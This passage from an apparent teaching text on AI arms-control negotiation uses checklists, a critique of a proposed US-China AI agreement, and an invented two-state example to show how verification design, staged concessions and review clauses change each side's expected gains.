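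| Does an expert claim rest on one interested source? | Every figure comes from the company selling the device | Have independent or joint teams repeat the test |
| Can institutions at home carry it out? | The plan depends on an agency or company nobody has consulted | Consult them first, or promise less |
| What if the technology changes? | The text fixes a number for years | Set review dates and say who can change the number |
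| What if a party leaves? | One side has already given something it can't take back | Trade in stages and use concessions that can be withdrawn |

The answers can conflict. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A, a proposed US-China agreement on AI, because it would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Those terms make it attractive in Beijing and probably unacceptable in Washington. A team that considers only what the foreign party gains will miss this domestic opposition.

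### An invented proposal and its revision

Suppose state A drafts an offer under which state B would announce large training runs and A would let B's companies rent advanced chips. The review finds several faults, and A rewrites the offer.

| Clause | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations for five years | 10²⁶ at first, with a review every six months |
| Check | A's inspectors copy the activity logs of B's data centres | B supplies hashed logs and opens random samples in a closed room |
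| Evidence for the check | Tests by the device's maker | A blind test by engineers from both states |
| Timing | All the chips and all B's data centres at once | Half of each now, and the rest if the device passes |
| Approval at home | Sought after signing | A's licensing office and B's industry ministry agree beforehand |
| Leaving | No rule | 60 days' notice, private talks on any dispute, then the rentals end |

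Copying the logs is as intrusive as examining what the chips compute, so under the scores from the earlier invented package, the first draft would leave B at −1 and B would refuse it. The hashed logs would leave B at +2.

A's gain depends on how well the less revealing check works. If *d* is the chance that it catches an undeclared run, the whole package is worth

5*d* − 3

to A, which needs *d* to be above 0.6. The maker says that *d* is 0.8, which would give A +1. A's own engineers think 0.4 is just as likely, which would give A −1. On average the full package is worth nothing to A, so it has no reason to sign.

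Trading in two halves changes this. If the device fails the test, A stops after the first half and loses only 0.5. If the device passes, A goes on to receive the full +1. The average is

½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = +0.25.

B can expect ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = +1.5, which is less than if everything started at once but better than no deal. This works only if the test is run honestly and B cannot interfere with it.

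The six-monthly review lets the two states lower the threshold as algorithms improve. It should also cover the checks, because Scher and Thiergart warn that spreading training runs over many sites could make verification much harder.

If B leaves, A can end the rentals, but it can't recover models that B has already trained on the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that working checks also make leaving less tempting by making it harder for a state to build a large lead. The talks are private because accusations become much harder to settle once governments have made them in public, a lesson Mayhew and colleagues draw from the collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

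A colleague playing B might still object that only B has to announce its training runs. A could accept the same duty, but its expected gain is only 0.25. If its companies estimated the harm from disclosure at more than that, A would have to ask B for something more.
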